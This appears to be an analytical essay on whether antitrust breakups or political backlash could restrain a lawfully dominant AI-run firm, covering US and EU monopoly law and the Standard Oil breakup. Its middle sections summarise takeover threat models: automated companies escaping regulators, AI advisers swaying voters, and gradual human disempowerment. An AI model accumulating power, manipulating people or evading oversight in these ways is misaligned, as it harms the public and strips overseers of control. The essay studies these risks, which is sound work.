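# Antitrust breakups and political backlash against lawfully dominant firms, and whether they would stop an AI-run firm

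## Lawful dominance and the ways to check it

Antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the United States, protects competition by restricting cartels, mergers and the abuse of monopoly power. Congress passed the first federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act, in 1890 in response to the "trusts", legal arrangements through which industrialists brought many companies under common ownership. Governments have since used antitrust law, along with regulation, special taxes and occasionally seizure, against firms that had grown powerful enough to alarm the public. Some of these firms had plainly cheated, but the harder cases have always been those that had mostly made something people wanted to buy.

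Artificial intelligence (AI) adds a new version of the hard case. Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, came to control a very large amount of money. If it drained other people's bank accounts, the legal position would be fairly simple, because theft is a crime and prosecutors can go after the proceeds and anybody who helped. But suppose it instead grew rich by running a company that sold better software and cheaper medicines than any competitor, to customers who paid willingly. Prosecutors would have no obvious crime to charge, whatever the AI meant to do with the profits, so any check on the firm would have to come from somewhere else.

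Antitrust law and political backlash are two possible checks on a dominant firm. Political backlash is public hostility to a firm or industry that shows in votes, laws, investigations or seizures. Antitrust law is difficult to use against lawful dominance, which is control of a market gained by means the law permits, such as a better product, lower costs or luck.

### AI-run firms and AI companies

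An AI-run firm is one where an AI system makes the important decisions, such as what to build, what to charge, which companies to buy and how to spend the profits, regardless of who legally owns the firm. This includes a firm whose human directors approve whatever the system proposes, but not one that uses thousands of AI agents while people still choose its products, prices and investments.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI systems and use them heavily in their own work, but they are not AI-run firms, because people sit on their boards, set their strategy and answer to courts and legislators. Lawsuits and public anger against them are therefore evidence of how societies treat powerful firms run by people, and bear on AI-run firms only by analogy. The line between the two kinds of firm is also blurry, since managers could hand over one kind of decision after another to AI without any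 public filing to show when the company became AI-run.

American antitrust law does not distinguish between firms run by people and firms run by AI. The Sherman Act applies to "every person" who monopolises, and it sets a separate fine for corporations. If an AI-run firm took the form of an ordinary corporation, it would be subject to the same rules as a steel company.

### The offence of monopolisation

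Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between firms, such as price fixing. Section 2 covers what a firm can do by itself, so it matters most for a single dominant company. The U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2023) makes it a felony to monopolise any part of interstate or foreign trade, or to attempt or conspire to do so. A corporation can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million, imprisoned for up to ten years, or both. The government can also bring a civil suit asking a judge for an order against the firm.

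Congress did not define "monopolize", and judges had to. The standard test comes from *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), a Supreme Court decision that FindLaw reproduces. Monopolisation has two elements:

1. The firm has monopoly power in a relevant market.
2. The firm willfully acquired or maintained that power, as opposed to growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

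*Monopolization and Related Offenses* gives the traditional definition of monopoly power as "the power to control prices or exclude competition". A firm can have it without being the only seller. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal civil enforcement with the Justice Department, describes it as significant and durable market power and notes that courts rarely find it where a firm has less than half of the sales in a market. Even at a high share, a court is unlikely to find monopoly power if new firms could easily enter and undercut the leader, because the leader's power would not be durable.

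Otherwise, whether a dominant firm has broken the law depends on its conduct. *The Morality of Monopolization Law*, a law review article, lists practices that courts have condemned: certain refusals to deal with rivals, contracts that shut rivals out, pricing below cost, and some conduct that is wrongful on other grounds. Grinnell was an easy case because the company's conduct clearly went beyond offering a better alarm. Through three affiliates, it controlled 87% of the national business in accredited central-station alarms, which alert a staffed office to a fire or burglary. The affiliates had divided up territories and services under written agreements dating from 1906 and 1907, bought some 30 competitors, and threatened retaliation against firms that considered entering the market.

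### Why a monopoly won on merit is legal

The most searching judicial discussion of a firm that dominates because its product really is better is in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945). The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case, which would ordinarily have gone to the Supreme Court. The company, known as Alcoa, held over 90% of the American market for new aluminium ingot. Judge Francis Caffey had already ruled against the government, finding that Alcoa was not an illegal monopoly, after a trial whose record ran to 58,000 pages, according to TIME's *ALUMINUM*.

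The appeals judges conceded a good deal to Alcoa's side. They reasoned that a firm may become a monopolist by accident, because the market has room for only one efficient plant, or because it outlasted its competitors through skill and hard work. They wrote that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins", because punishing a firm for its skill and hard work would punish what the Act is supposed to encourage.

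Alcoa lost even though the judges were willing to assume that it had behaved blamelessly since 1912. In that year it had two ingot plants and made less than 42 million pounds. By 1934 it had five plants and made about 327 million pounds, and no other company in the United States had produced any ingot in the meantime. The judges reasoned that nobody had forced Alcoa to keep doubling its capacity before others could enter. They could think of no more effective way to exclude a newcomer than to meet it with new capacity and an experienced organisation already in place. Alcoa had earned only about ten per cent on its capital, but this did not help its case, because charging fair prices does not stop a firm from being a monopolist.

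If courts followed this reasoning today, they could apply it to an AI-run firm that did nothing worse than reinvest every dollar and expand ahead of demand, since such a firm might look a lot like Alcoa. But a government could not safely count on courts doing so. Chicago school economists later argued that building capacity in advance can help or harm competition, depending on the circumstances, and from the mid-1970s judges increasingly accepted their general approach.

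 The Supreme Court's own recent language is also much friendlier to monopolists.

That language comes from a dispute over telephone lines. Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York, had a duty under the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to share its network with competitors, and in late 1999 competitors complained that many of their orders were going unfilled. Regulators responded within months. Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury and owed the competitors $10 million. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon under section 2. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that having monopoly power and charging monopoly prices is lawful unless accompanied by anticompetitive conduct, and is even "an important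 element of the free-market system". The Justice Department had also argued in its brief that section 2 does not prohibit monopoly status as such.

The Court reasoned that the chance to charge monopoly prices, "at least for a short period", draws talented people into business and leads them to take risks that produce innovation. This argument is sensible for human entrepreneurs whose lead will probably fade, but weaker for a misaligned AI that needs no such encouragement and whose lead keeps growing. Still, a defendant does not have to show that the argument fits its own case. The rule protects a firm as long as it has not excluded rivals by improper means.

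### The European "special responsibility"

European law also allows a firm to become dominant, but it places more demands on dominant firms. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) say that a firm may acquire such a position through its own skills and abilities. A firm is dominant if it can act to an appreciable extent independently of competitors, customers and consumers. A market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough by itself to show dominance, which is generally unlikely below 40%.

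Under EU law, a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to distort effective competition. It may have to give up practices that its smaller rivals may still use. Article 102 also prohibits excessive prices and unfair trading terms, whereas an American monopolist may charge as much as customers will pay.

This might add less against an AI-run firm than it seems to. The European Commission also accepts that competition on the merits may drive less efficient firms out of the market, and it must generally show that the dominant firm's conduct could exclude or hold back equally efficient rivals. If an AI-run firm were simply better at business than every company run by people, their disappearance would not by itself be an abuse. But the rules leave officials a lot of discretion, which would be useful to a regulator facing an AI-run firm. Abbott (2026), writing about ordinary firms in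 *Competing Too Well*, complains that the Commission still has considerable room to decide when vigorous competition has become unlawful exclusion.

### The tools and who can use them

The table lists antitrust orders and the other measures a government could take, with the body that would have to act in each case.

| Tool | What it does | Who can use it | Proof of a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
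| Structural remedy | Changes who owns what, through a breakup or a forced sale | Courts in the United States; the Commission in the EU | Yes |
| Behavioural remedy | Leaves ownership alone and orders the firm to do, or stop doing, particular things | Courts and competition agencies | Yes |
| Consent decree | Turns a settlement between firm and government into a binding order | Agencies negotiate it; a court or agency enters it | No, but the government needs a plausible claim |
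| Utility regulation | Sets prices, service duties or terms of access | Legislatures create it; agencies run it | No |
| Special tax | Takes extra revenue from a particular industry or kind of firm | Legislatures | No |
| No-fault breakup | Splits a firm under a law that does not require proof of wrongdoing | Legislatures pass the law; courts or agencies apply it | No |
| Public ownership | Transfers the firm to the state, usually for compensation | Legislatures, with the executive | No |
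| Seizure | Takes control of a firm or its assets, sometimes temporarily | Executives, usually under powers from a legislature | Depends on the power |

The Sherman Act lets U.S. district courts "prevent and restrain" violations, in language the U.S. Supreme Court (1956) quoted in a case about du Pont's cellophane business. The FTC generally proceeds under a different statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition".

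A single decree can combine structural and behavioural remedies, as the one in *Grinnell* did. The trial court ordered Grinnell to give up its stock in the three alarm companies, which is a structural remedy. It also imposed behavioural remedies, requiring the alarm companies to file their prices with the Justice Department and barring the defendants from buying any other firm in the market. The Supreme Court thought the structural remedy did not go far enough. The largest affiliate, ADT, had no accredited competitor in 92 of the 115 cities where it operated, so separating it from Grinnell would leave most of its local monopolies intact. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which parts of ADT to sell.

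The trial court had also forbidden the defendants to employ Grinnell's president, James Fleming. The government conceded that this was too harsh, and the Supreme Court agreed, though it added that such an order might be appropriate where predatory conduct was conspicuous. So American courts have at least considered removing the person who runs a monopoly. In 1966, the Court did not have to consider what the equivalent order would be for a monopoly run by software.

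A monopoly can end before a court decides on a remedy. The remedy stage of Alcoa's case waited until after the Second World War, as Whittemore recounts in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, and by then the company controlled less than half of the aluminium industry. The monopoly that the judges had condemned in 1945 was gone, but the government still asked for the company to be split in two.

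The tools can also interfere with each other. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court reasoned in part that regulators were already overseeing Verizon, so an antitrust suit would add little benefit and might mistakenly deter legitimate competition. Regulating a dominant firm may therefore make judges more reluctant to apply antitrust law to it, even when the legislature has expressly preserved antitrust claims, as Congress did in the 1996 Act.

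The last column of the table matters most for an AI-run firm that won its markets fairly. A court cannot order a breakup without a violation, and a firm that has committed none has little reason to sign a consent decree. Regulation, special taxes, no-fault breakups and public ownership require no violation, but they do need legislators willing to act against a company whose customers may be happy with it.

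## Four views on whether an AI-run firm would be stopped

Legislators who wanted to act against a lawful, popular, AI-run firm would have plenty of tools. Writers on corporate power and on AI disagree about whether legislators would use them and whether doing so would help. Their answers fall roughly into four views. The state-prevails view is that governments subdue any firm that grows too powerful and would subdue an AI-run one too. The too-late view is that society would respond only after it had lost the ability to stop the firm. The no-response view is that the law permits such dominance and politics would protect it. The markets-first view is that rivals and new technology end a firm's dominance before governments do.

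Hardly any of the writers cited here set out to answer this exact question. Some wrote about companies with human managers, and others about AI in general. Several give evidence for a view they do not hold.

### The state-prevails view

Even the richest company operates within a legal system it doesn't run. The state enforces the company's contracts, protects its property and taxes its profits, and can send in the police as a last resort.

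The economist Luigi Zingales fears corporate power, so the limits he acknowledges in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) are useful evidence here. He notes that corporations made up 69 of the 100 largest companies and governments by revenue in 2015, and that some large corporations had more lawyers than the US Justice Department. By his account, the only state powers they lacked were the power to wage war and the legal power to detain people. Someone who holds the state-prevails view can accept all of this and reply that those two powers are enough for a government to prevail whenever it is willing to use them.

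The careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as 1% of global GDP, while the largest national economy earns up to a quarter. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any corporation. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility of a government taking de facto control of corporations.

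American history gives the view some support, much of which Zingales himself describes. Congress barred corporations from giving money directly to federal candidates in 1907, made antitrust enforcement easier in 1914, and in the 1930s passed laws that separated investment banks from commercial banks and broke up pyramids of utility companies. In his account, these reforms tamed what had been an overwhelming political force.

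Katja Grace also used the comparison with corporations in the debate over whether AI threatens human survival. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) restates the standard argument that advanced AI would lead to catastrophe, with corporations in place of AI systems. In this version, corporations probably pursue goals, since goal-directed behaviour is economically useful. Their goals probably conflict badly with human ones. A company that cared only about revenue, for example, might prosper for a time and then use its influence in ways that blatantly harmed society. Corporations far more capable than individual people would take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources. Yet people do not generally think that corporations will destroy humanity, and Grace concludes that the argument proves too much if it implies that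 they will.

This is a fairly narrow claim about the quality of an argument. Grace describes corporations as powerful and power-seeking, with goals that differ from human goals but overlap enough that many people are glad corporations exist. She says that people and organised groups can keep the problems under control, "for some definition of 'under control'", but she does not say that governments have successfully restrained corporations. Her essay ends by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", although she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

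Grace also anticipates the obvious reply that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or that they lack the intelligence or coherence to take over. She answers that anyone making the argument about AI then needs to mention these differences. That is logically fair, but the differences limit how much reassurance we can draw from the corporate record about an AI-run firm. If past companies behaved tolerably because managers had consciences, employees leaked documents and directors feared prison, an AI-run firm would lack most of those restraints. If courts and tax collectors restrained companies from outside, those restraints would remain. We cannot easily tell from the history of corporations which explanation is right, because people ran every giant company.

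Another of Grace's examples is closer to an AI-run firm. She imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share "within broad legality". In her scenario, everyone buys incredible amounts from Amazon and people often wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone never seems to be the AI's best strategy. A government might never need to subdue such a firm.

Grace also doubts that AI systems would get rich, because they would probably receive no wages and their human owners would keep the proceeds of their work. An AI-run firm has legal owners too, so a government has somebody to summon, tax or replace. But legal ownership matters less once an AI decides how to spend the profits, and Grace sees a constant risk that AI systems would persuade people to hand them power.

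### The too-late view

A government can be stronger than any firm and still fail, if it waits until shutting the firm down would cut off its own citizens' food and electricity. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single system, company or person is the cause. In the first of them, automated companies form what he calls a "production web":

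1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software, which studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work.
2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that do not automate their decisions begin to fall behind, so the rest come under strong pressure to do so.
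3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a web that can operate without input from any company outside it.
4. One of these companies develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of the companies. The workers receive very generous retirement packages.
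5. The companies sell people a wealth of goods at very low prices. Each of them roughly aims to maximise production in its sector, but its true objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters.
6. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail and learn little from audits. Board members, who still exist, can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it.
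7. People eventually become certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are so widespread, well defended and bound up with basic needs that nobody can stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

Critch writes that antitrust law fails in this story because it relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges a firm's conduct mainly by its effect on customers through prices, output and quality. When goods are cheap and plentiful, harm is difficult or impossible for a plaintiff to show. Critch slightly overstates the legal obstacle, since fair prices did not protect Alcoa from liability, but courts that follow *Trinko* would probably still side with the companies in the story.

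Critch has another version of the story for readers who doubt that regulators would fail to notice. In it, the banks automate too, so the paper trail survives, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies spend their money and how that spending will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their own rules or become insignificant. When people finally ask officials to shut the companies down, the officials find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

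The different versions have the same outcome because competitive pressure drives all of them. Critch compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Similarly, a government that shut down one automated company would leave its competitors running, with the same reasons to automate as before. Critch would rather reduce the pressure to produce, alongside efforts to give each AI system the right goals. This argument counts against antitrust breakups in particular, because they create more competitors, and competition pushes people out of the decisions in the production web.

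Critch gives his story no dates or probabilities, and his companies escape partly because people wait for certainty, which governments do not usually require before they regulate an industry. Competition alone also does not explain why the harmful companies would win, since a company whose AI faithfully served human shareholders could automate just as fully and sell just as cheaply. If we assume that a misaligned AI already runs a large firm, we no longer need to explain how it won, but the other gaps remain. Critch thinks the problems are tractable, though he does not try to persuade readers of this in the essay.

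### The no-response view

Zingales's main argument explains why the political reforms he describes were hard to win. He warns of a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which a firm uses money to gain political power and then uses that power to make more money. Market power strengthens the circle because a dominant firm has more influence with officials than an ordinary competitor. It also has more reason to seek influence, because it has more to lose if the public or a rival interest group persuades the state to take its profits away. Fear of political backlash is therefore one reason dominant firms lobby, and that lobbying makes backlash less effective.

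His oldest example is the East India Company, which began in 1600 with a monopoly meant to last fifteen years. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of its shares to force a merger. The company lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for a renewed monopoly, and it used lobbying and bribes to keep the last of its privileges, the tea trade, until 1833.

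Modern firms seem to need much less money to gain political influence. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, when its revenue was about $80 billion. Zingales suspects that the unspoken promise of a future job influences officials more than cash does, at least when they expect the firm to survive. He observes that at the height of the 2008 financial crisis, a job offer from JPMorgan Chase was worth more than one from Citigroup.

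He also cites research showing that regulators were about 45% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. Federal monopolisation cases fell from an average of 15.7 a year in 1970–1999 to 2.8 in 2000–2014. Lobbying may not have caused this fall, because judges had also become more sceptical of such cases.

An AI-run firm would fit this account imperfectly. A company with few employees has few jobs to offer officials, and it will not be the largest employer in any constituency. But Zingales lists other sources of influence, such as data, advertising, media ownership and research funding, and an AI-run firm could have them all. He also describes the circle as a risk that a country can escape. He puts his hope in independent courts and media, tougher antitrust enforcement, limits on officials moving into industry jobs and, above all, public awareness.

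Eric Posner (2024), a law professor at the University of Chicago, applies a similar worry to AI in *The AI Octopus*, published by Project Syndicate. He draws on legal scholars who see an oligopoly forming, particularly Narechania and Sitaraman (2024). In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they found that a few entrenched companies controlled the technologies on which AI applications depend. When Posner wrote, Nvidia made most of the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. He adds that the executives knew one another through boards, investments and joint research projects. These ties make it easier for companies to collude, which is illegal, and to coordinate without any agreement, which is legal but still bad for consumers.

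Posner compares these companies to the "money trust", the group of banks that financed American industry in the late nineteenth century. Unlike an oil company, which dominates one industry, a bank can press firms in every industry to merge or change course. He thinks technology companies now have similar reach and know far more about their customers than any bank did. The top seven accounted for 30% of the value of the S&P 500 share index, against 16–19% for banks at their peak in the 1920s. He expects that if AI becomes an input to every industry, economic concentration and corporate political power will exceed anything in the past.

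He does not go as far as saying that nobody would respond. He says the money trust provoked antitrust laws in 1890 and 1914, a central bank in 1913, and laws that broke up banks in the 1930s. This history supports the view that the state prevails more than the view that nobody responds, although the process took over forty years.

The more radical reason to expect no response is that governments might stop needing their citizens. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) notes that modern states depend on people to work and pay taxes. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens had a say. AI might also give the state more influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against it. The paper argues that economic, cultural and political changes would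 reinforce one another until people had permanently lost their influence, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on the economics of AI, compares such governments to rentier states, which depend on income from oil or another resource and tend to do worse by their ordinary citizens than economically diverse countries at the same level. 80,000 Hours describes how this might affect antitrust policy in an invented scenario where AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger that would put 60% of the computing power behind American AI under one company. Economic models predict that China will overtake the United States and that the economy will collapse. Voters ask their personal AI advisers, most of which come from the two merging companies. The advisers say the merger serves the national interest,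 and the president's proposal fails.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the convincing versions of their story either assume misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. This is a serious objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a separate kind of risk. It matters less for a firm run by a misaligned AI, because that case already assumes misalignment.

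A state's dependence on a firm could also lead the state to take it over. Zingales recalls that British Petroleum once had a near-monopoly on economic power in Iran, and that its Middle Eastern operations ended in nationalisation. A government that relies on one company for most of its revenue has a strong motive to own it. Nationalisation would do little for citizens who had lost their say, but it would stop the firm from acting on its own.

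### The markets-first view

Perhaps governments will not have to do anything. The economist Joseph Schumpeter popularised the term "creative destruction" for how new products and methods ruin firms that depend on old ones. Blockbuster's network of video shops looked like a strong barrier to competitors until people could rent films over the internet.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib apply this tradition to AI in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a reply to Narechania and Sitaraman in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online companion. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could, such as rail service between two towns. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is not one, although it looks like one at first because training a leading model is very expensive and answering a question with it is cheap.

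Goldstein and Salib answer that the expense of training a model protects a leader only briefly. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, a figure that leaves out its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. They argue that railway monopolies would have been much less of a problem if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century. They also doubt that a popular model keeps improving just because it collects more data from its users, since developers now improve models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers.

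If they are wrong and AI does turn out to be a natural monopoly, they think the government should do "nothing, at least for now". Like the Supreme Court in *Trinko*, they think temporary monopoly profits encourage innovation, and they expect competitors a few months behind to reduce those profits soon anyway. They object most strongly to regulating AI companies as utilities, because officials would have to guess which line of research will succeed. Regulation also often outlasts the monopoly that justified it, according to a textbook they quote on the American railways, which lost much of their cost advantage to lorries in the 1920s.

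The essay covers companies that sell general-purpose AI models and deliberately leaves out chips and cloud computing. An AI-run firm could instead grow rich by using a model to make other things. If it patented a new medicine, a rival that had an equally good AI six months later still could not sell the same drug. The firm could also keep its best system private, leaving rivals less to imitate.

Competition also does not keep firms small. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies that each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 and keep about 1% of that revenue as profit. They describe these companies as immensely powerful even though none has any monopoly power. Each company's revenue would equal about 1.5% of a $672 trillion world economy, a larger share than 80,000 Hours reports for any company now. This might be an excellent result for shoppers and investors, but a misaligned AI that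 directed $10 trillion of spending a year could do a great deal of damage even with a thin profit margin, and nothing in the theory of competition implies that competition would prevent it.

### Where the views part

Legislators would mostly determine whether the law could reach a firm that broke no rule. On the view that the state prevails, they can always pass a new law, as Congress did for the banks in the 1930s. Zingales would reply that a dominant firm helps to write the laws. What governments have done to lawful firms is therefore better evidence than what the law allowed them to do.

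The views also differ on whether breakups reduce power. Zingales gives a reason to think they do, which is that firms in a fragmented, competitive economy find it hard to shape politics to suit themselves. On Critch's account, the separate companies that a breakup creates would face the same pressure to automate and might soon form a web again. Both could be right, because a breakup might weaken a firm's owners without putting people back in charge of its decisions. It therefore matters how past breakups affected the companies' owners, profits and political influence.

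Whether political will forms and survives lobbying depends partly on how people see the firm. Critch's companies win over customers with cheap goods, and the merger in the 80,000 Hours scenario goes ahead because voters trust the advice they receive. But 80,000 Hours also notes that extreme concentration would threaten most people who are powerful today, and that they would fight to keep what they have. A billionaire about to lose an industry to an AI could spend more on opposing the firm than a dissatisfied customer could.

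The too-late view and the state-prevails view differ more over timing than over strength. Grace considers a future in which several decades pass before AI does most of the world's thinking, giving people long practice in dealing with its attempts to gain power. In Critch's story, the step from automated management to companies with no human workers takes a few years. A forty-year reform effort like the one against the money trust could work on Grace's timetable but would come too late on Critch's. Market competition may also be too slow on Critch's timetable, since lorries took decades to undermine the railways.

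The last disagreement is over whether the state's tools would work on an AI at all. A fine hurts shareholders, a prison sentence frightens executives, and a court can order a company to sell a factory because somebody will carry out the sale. Each depends on people who have something to lose or who obey the court. The view that the state would prevail holds only if enough such people remain in or around an AI-run firm, or if the state can seize the machines without their help.

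## Standard Oil and the 1911 breakup

Standard Oil is the most famous example of a government breaking up a dominant company. It controlled about nine-tenths of the American petroleum industry by the end of the 1870s, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order dissolving it. By then competitors had taken a good deal of its market, and its shareholders did very well after the breakup. Both facts weaken the case as evidence that the state prevails over dominant firms. The case is also an awkward precedent for a firm that merely sells better products, because Standard Oil gained its position partly by methods that many people at the time considered unfair.

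### From refinery to holding company

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, much of it into kerosene for lamps. According to the historian Naomi Lamoreaux's *The Problem of Bigness* (2019), the company's share of the industry rose from about 4% to 90% within the decade. Much of this growth came from buying competitors. The federal government later alleged that by 1872 Rockefeller's group had acquired all but three or four of the 35 to 40 refineries in Cleveland.

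Customers had little reason to complain. Refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 cents during the 1870s, much faster than prices in general, and its real price then stayed roughly flat into the twentieth century. People at the time credited new oil fields rather than Standard.

Ohio law did not allow one corporation to own shares in another, so Standard's lawyers devised the trust. In January 1882 the shareholders of forty companies, including Standard, handed their shares to a board of trustees in return for certificates that entitled them to part of the combined profits. The trustees voted all the shares, so they could run the forty companies as one. Producers of whisky, lead, sugar and cottonseed oil soon copied the arrangement.

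Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to revoke Standard's charter. Marcus Hanna, a Republican Party boss in the state, warned Watson in a letter that involving his office in such litigation was "a great mistake" for a man in line for promotion. A later attorney general claimed that Watson had also turned down repeated bribes, a claim Lamoreaux considers difficult to substantiate. Watson won in March 1892. The Ohio Supreme Court declared the trust void, but it let Standard keep its charter and told the company to withdraw from the trust.

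Ohio won its case, but very little changed. The trust had controlled 84 companies, and by the federal government's account it moved its shares in 64 of them to the other 20. Ohio began contempt proceedings in 1897. By then New Jersey had changed its law to permit holding companies, which are corporations that exist to own other corporations. The monopoly survived by moving there in 1899, when the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey issued about $97 million of its own shares in exchange for the shares in the rest of the group. Critch's story of automated companies includes countries that loosen their rules to attract business, much as New Jersey had done for the trusts.

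### Who turned against Standard Oil

Independent producers in the Pennsylvania oil fields were the first to organise against Standard. In 1872 the railways serving the region planned to end their price wars by using a group of large refiners called the South Improvement Company. The refiners would divide their oil shipments among the railways in agreed shares. In return, each refiner would receive a rebate, or discount, on its own shipments and a "drawback", a payment on every barrel its competitors shipped. The producers' sometimes violent opposition forced the railways to abandon the plan, but for several months it had looked likely to go ahead. During that time Rockefeller persuaded most of Cleveland's other refiners to sell to him.

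Farmers also resented the railways, which gave secret discounts to big shippers and charged small ones more. Farmers' associations, such as the Grange, campaigned for regulation in the 1870s and 1880s, and in 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which outlawed rebates. More than a dozen states passed antitrust laws before Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. In 1911, Justice Harlan recalled "a deep feeling of unrest" in 1890 and a widespread fear that a few rich men and corporations would control the country's entire business.

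The first federal antitrust efforts may have encouraged mergers. Bittlingmayer (1996) notes that federal law treated cartels more harshly than merged firms, especially before 1904. Companies that could not safely agree on prices therefore had a reason to merge. Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations, and Lamoreaux estimates that about a third of these combinations began with over 70% of their markets.

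Journalists then gave the public a detailed account of how Standard had grown. Ida Tarbell, whose father had worked in the Pennsylvania oil fields, published a history of the company in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902 and as a book in 1904. She and other critics focused on its treatment of competitors and its political influence. They had some evidence of political influence, since Standard had given $250,000 to Hanna's fund to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the 1896 Democratic presidential candidate. A cartoon from the period, reproduced by the American Economic Association, shows a tentacle reaching for the White House.

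President Theodore Roosevelt divided large companies into good and bad trusts. In the EconoFact interview *Are Past Antitrust Approaches Appropriate Today* (2024), Lamoreaux says the distinction had to do with ruthlessness and that people saw Standard as a bad trust. In 1906 the federal Bureau of Corporations, which investigated businesses, reported that Standard was still receiving what amounted to rebates. Congress closed the loophole, and the Justice Department sued Standard that November. States had filed at least 20 suits of their own since 1904.

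Cheap kerosene did not protect Standard from any of this. Critch's companies and the merging AI companies in the 80,000 Hours scenario escape control largely because the public is content with them. Most of the pressure on Standard, however, came from people who were not judging it as customers. Ruined refiners, squeezed producers and small shippers knew who had hurt them, and reporters could interview them. An AI-run firm that displaced thousands of businesses would make similar enemies, even if its prices were very low.

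### The rule of reason

The federal suit named Standard Oil of New Jersey, about 70 other companies and partnerships, and seven individuals, including Rockefeller. A court-appointed examiner spent nearly two years collecting evidence. Four judges ruled for the government in November 1909, and the Supreme Court heard the case twice before upholding their ruling on 15 May 1911. Chief Justice White called the record, which ran to 23 volumes and about 12,000 pages, "a jungle of conflicting testimony" (*Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.*, 1911).

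Standard's lawyers argued that its size came from lawful competition and exceptional business skill. They said the company had increased production and made oil cheaper, and that any wrongdoing was either unusual or common practice at the time.

White first had to decide what the Sherman Act prohibited. Section 1 bans "every" contract or combination in restraint of trade, and almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a refiner that promises its oil to one buyer cannot sell it to another. White concluded that Congress had meant to prohibit only undue restraints, and that judges must decide which restraints are undue. This test became known as the rule of reason. He also applied it to monopolisation under section 2, and observed that the Act does not directly prohibit monopoly itself.

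White reasoned that combining so many companies under one owner created a presumption that the people behind it meant to exclude others from the industry, and that their conduct made the presumption conclusive. He cited their efforts to drive competitors out before 1882, their slow compliance with Ohio's judgment, their absorption of the means of transporting oil, and their division of the country into districts that each belonged to a single Standard company.

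Justice Harlan agreed that Standard had broken the law but objected to the new rule. He thought the majority was rewriting the statute, because the Court had refused to read the word "unreasonable" into the Act some fifteen years earlier and Congress had let that decision stand. The rule survived, and the modern test for monopolisation still distinguishes having a monopoly from excluding others to get or keep one. If an AI-run firm expanded by building its own factories and software, a court would have neither the mergers that created White's presumption nor the conduct that confirmed it.

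The trusts remained a political issue after the decision. In the 1912 presidential election, William Howard Taft, the Republican president, defended his prosecutions under the Sherman Act. Roosevelt, who ran for the new Progressive Party, wanted a federal commission to supervise large corporations. Woodrow Wilson, the Democrat, advised by the lawyer Louis Brandeis, promised to restore competition by banning the practices that destroyed it. Eugene Debs, the Socialist, wanted public ownership and won about 6% of the vote. None of the four proposed leaving the trusts alone, which is hard to reconcile with the view that politics protects dominant firms. Wilson won, and in 1914 Congress created the FTC and passed the Clayton Act, which prohibited specific practices.

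### Rebates, price wars and the railway cartel

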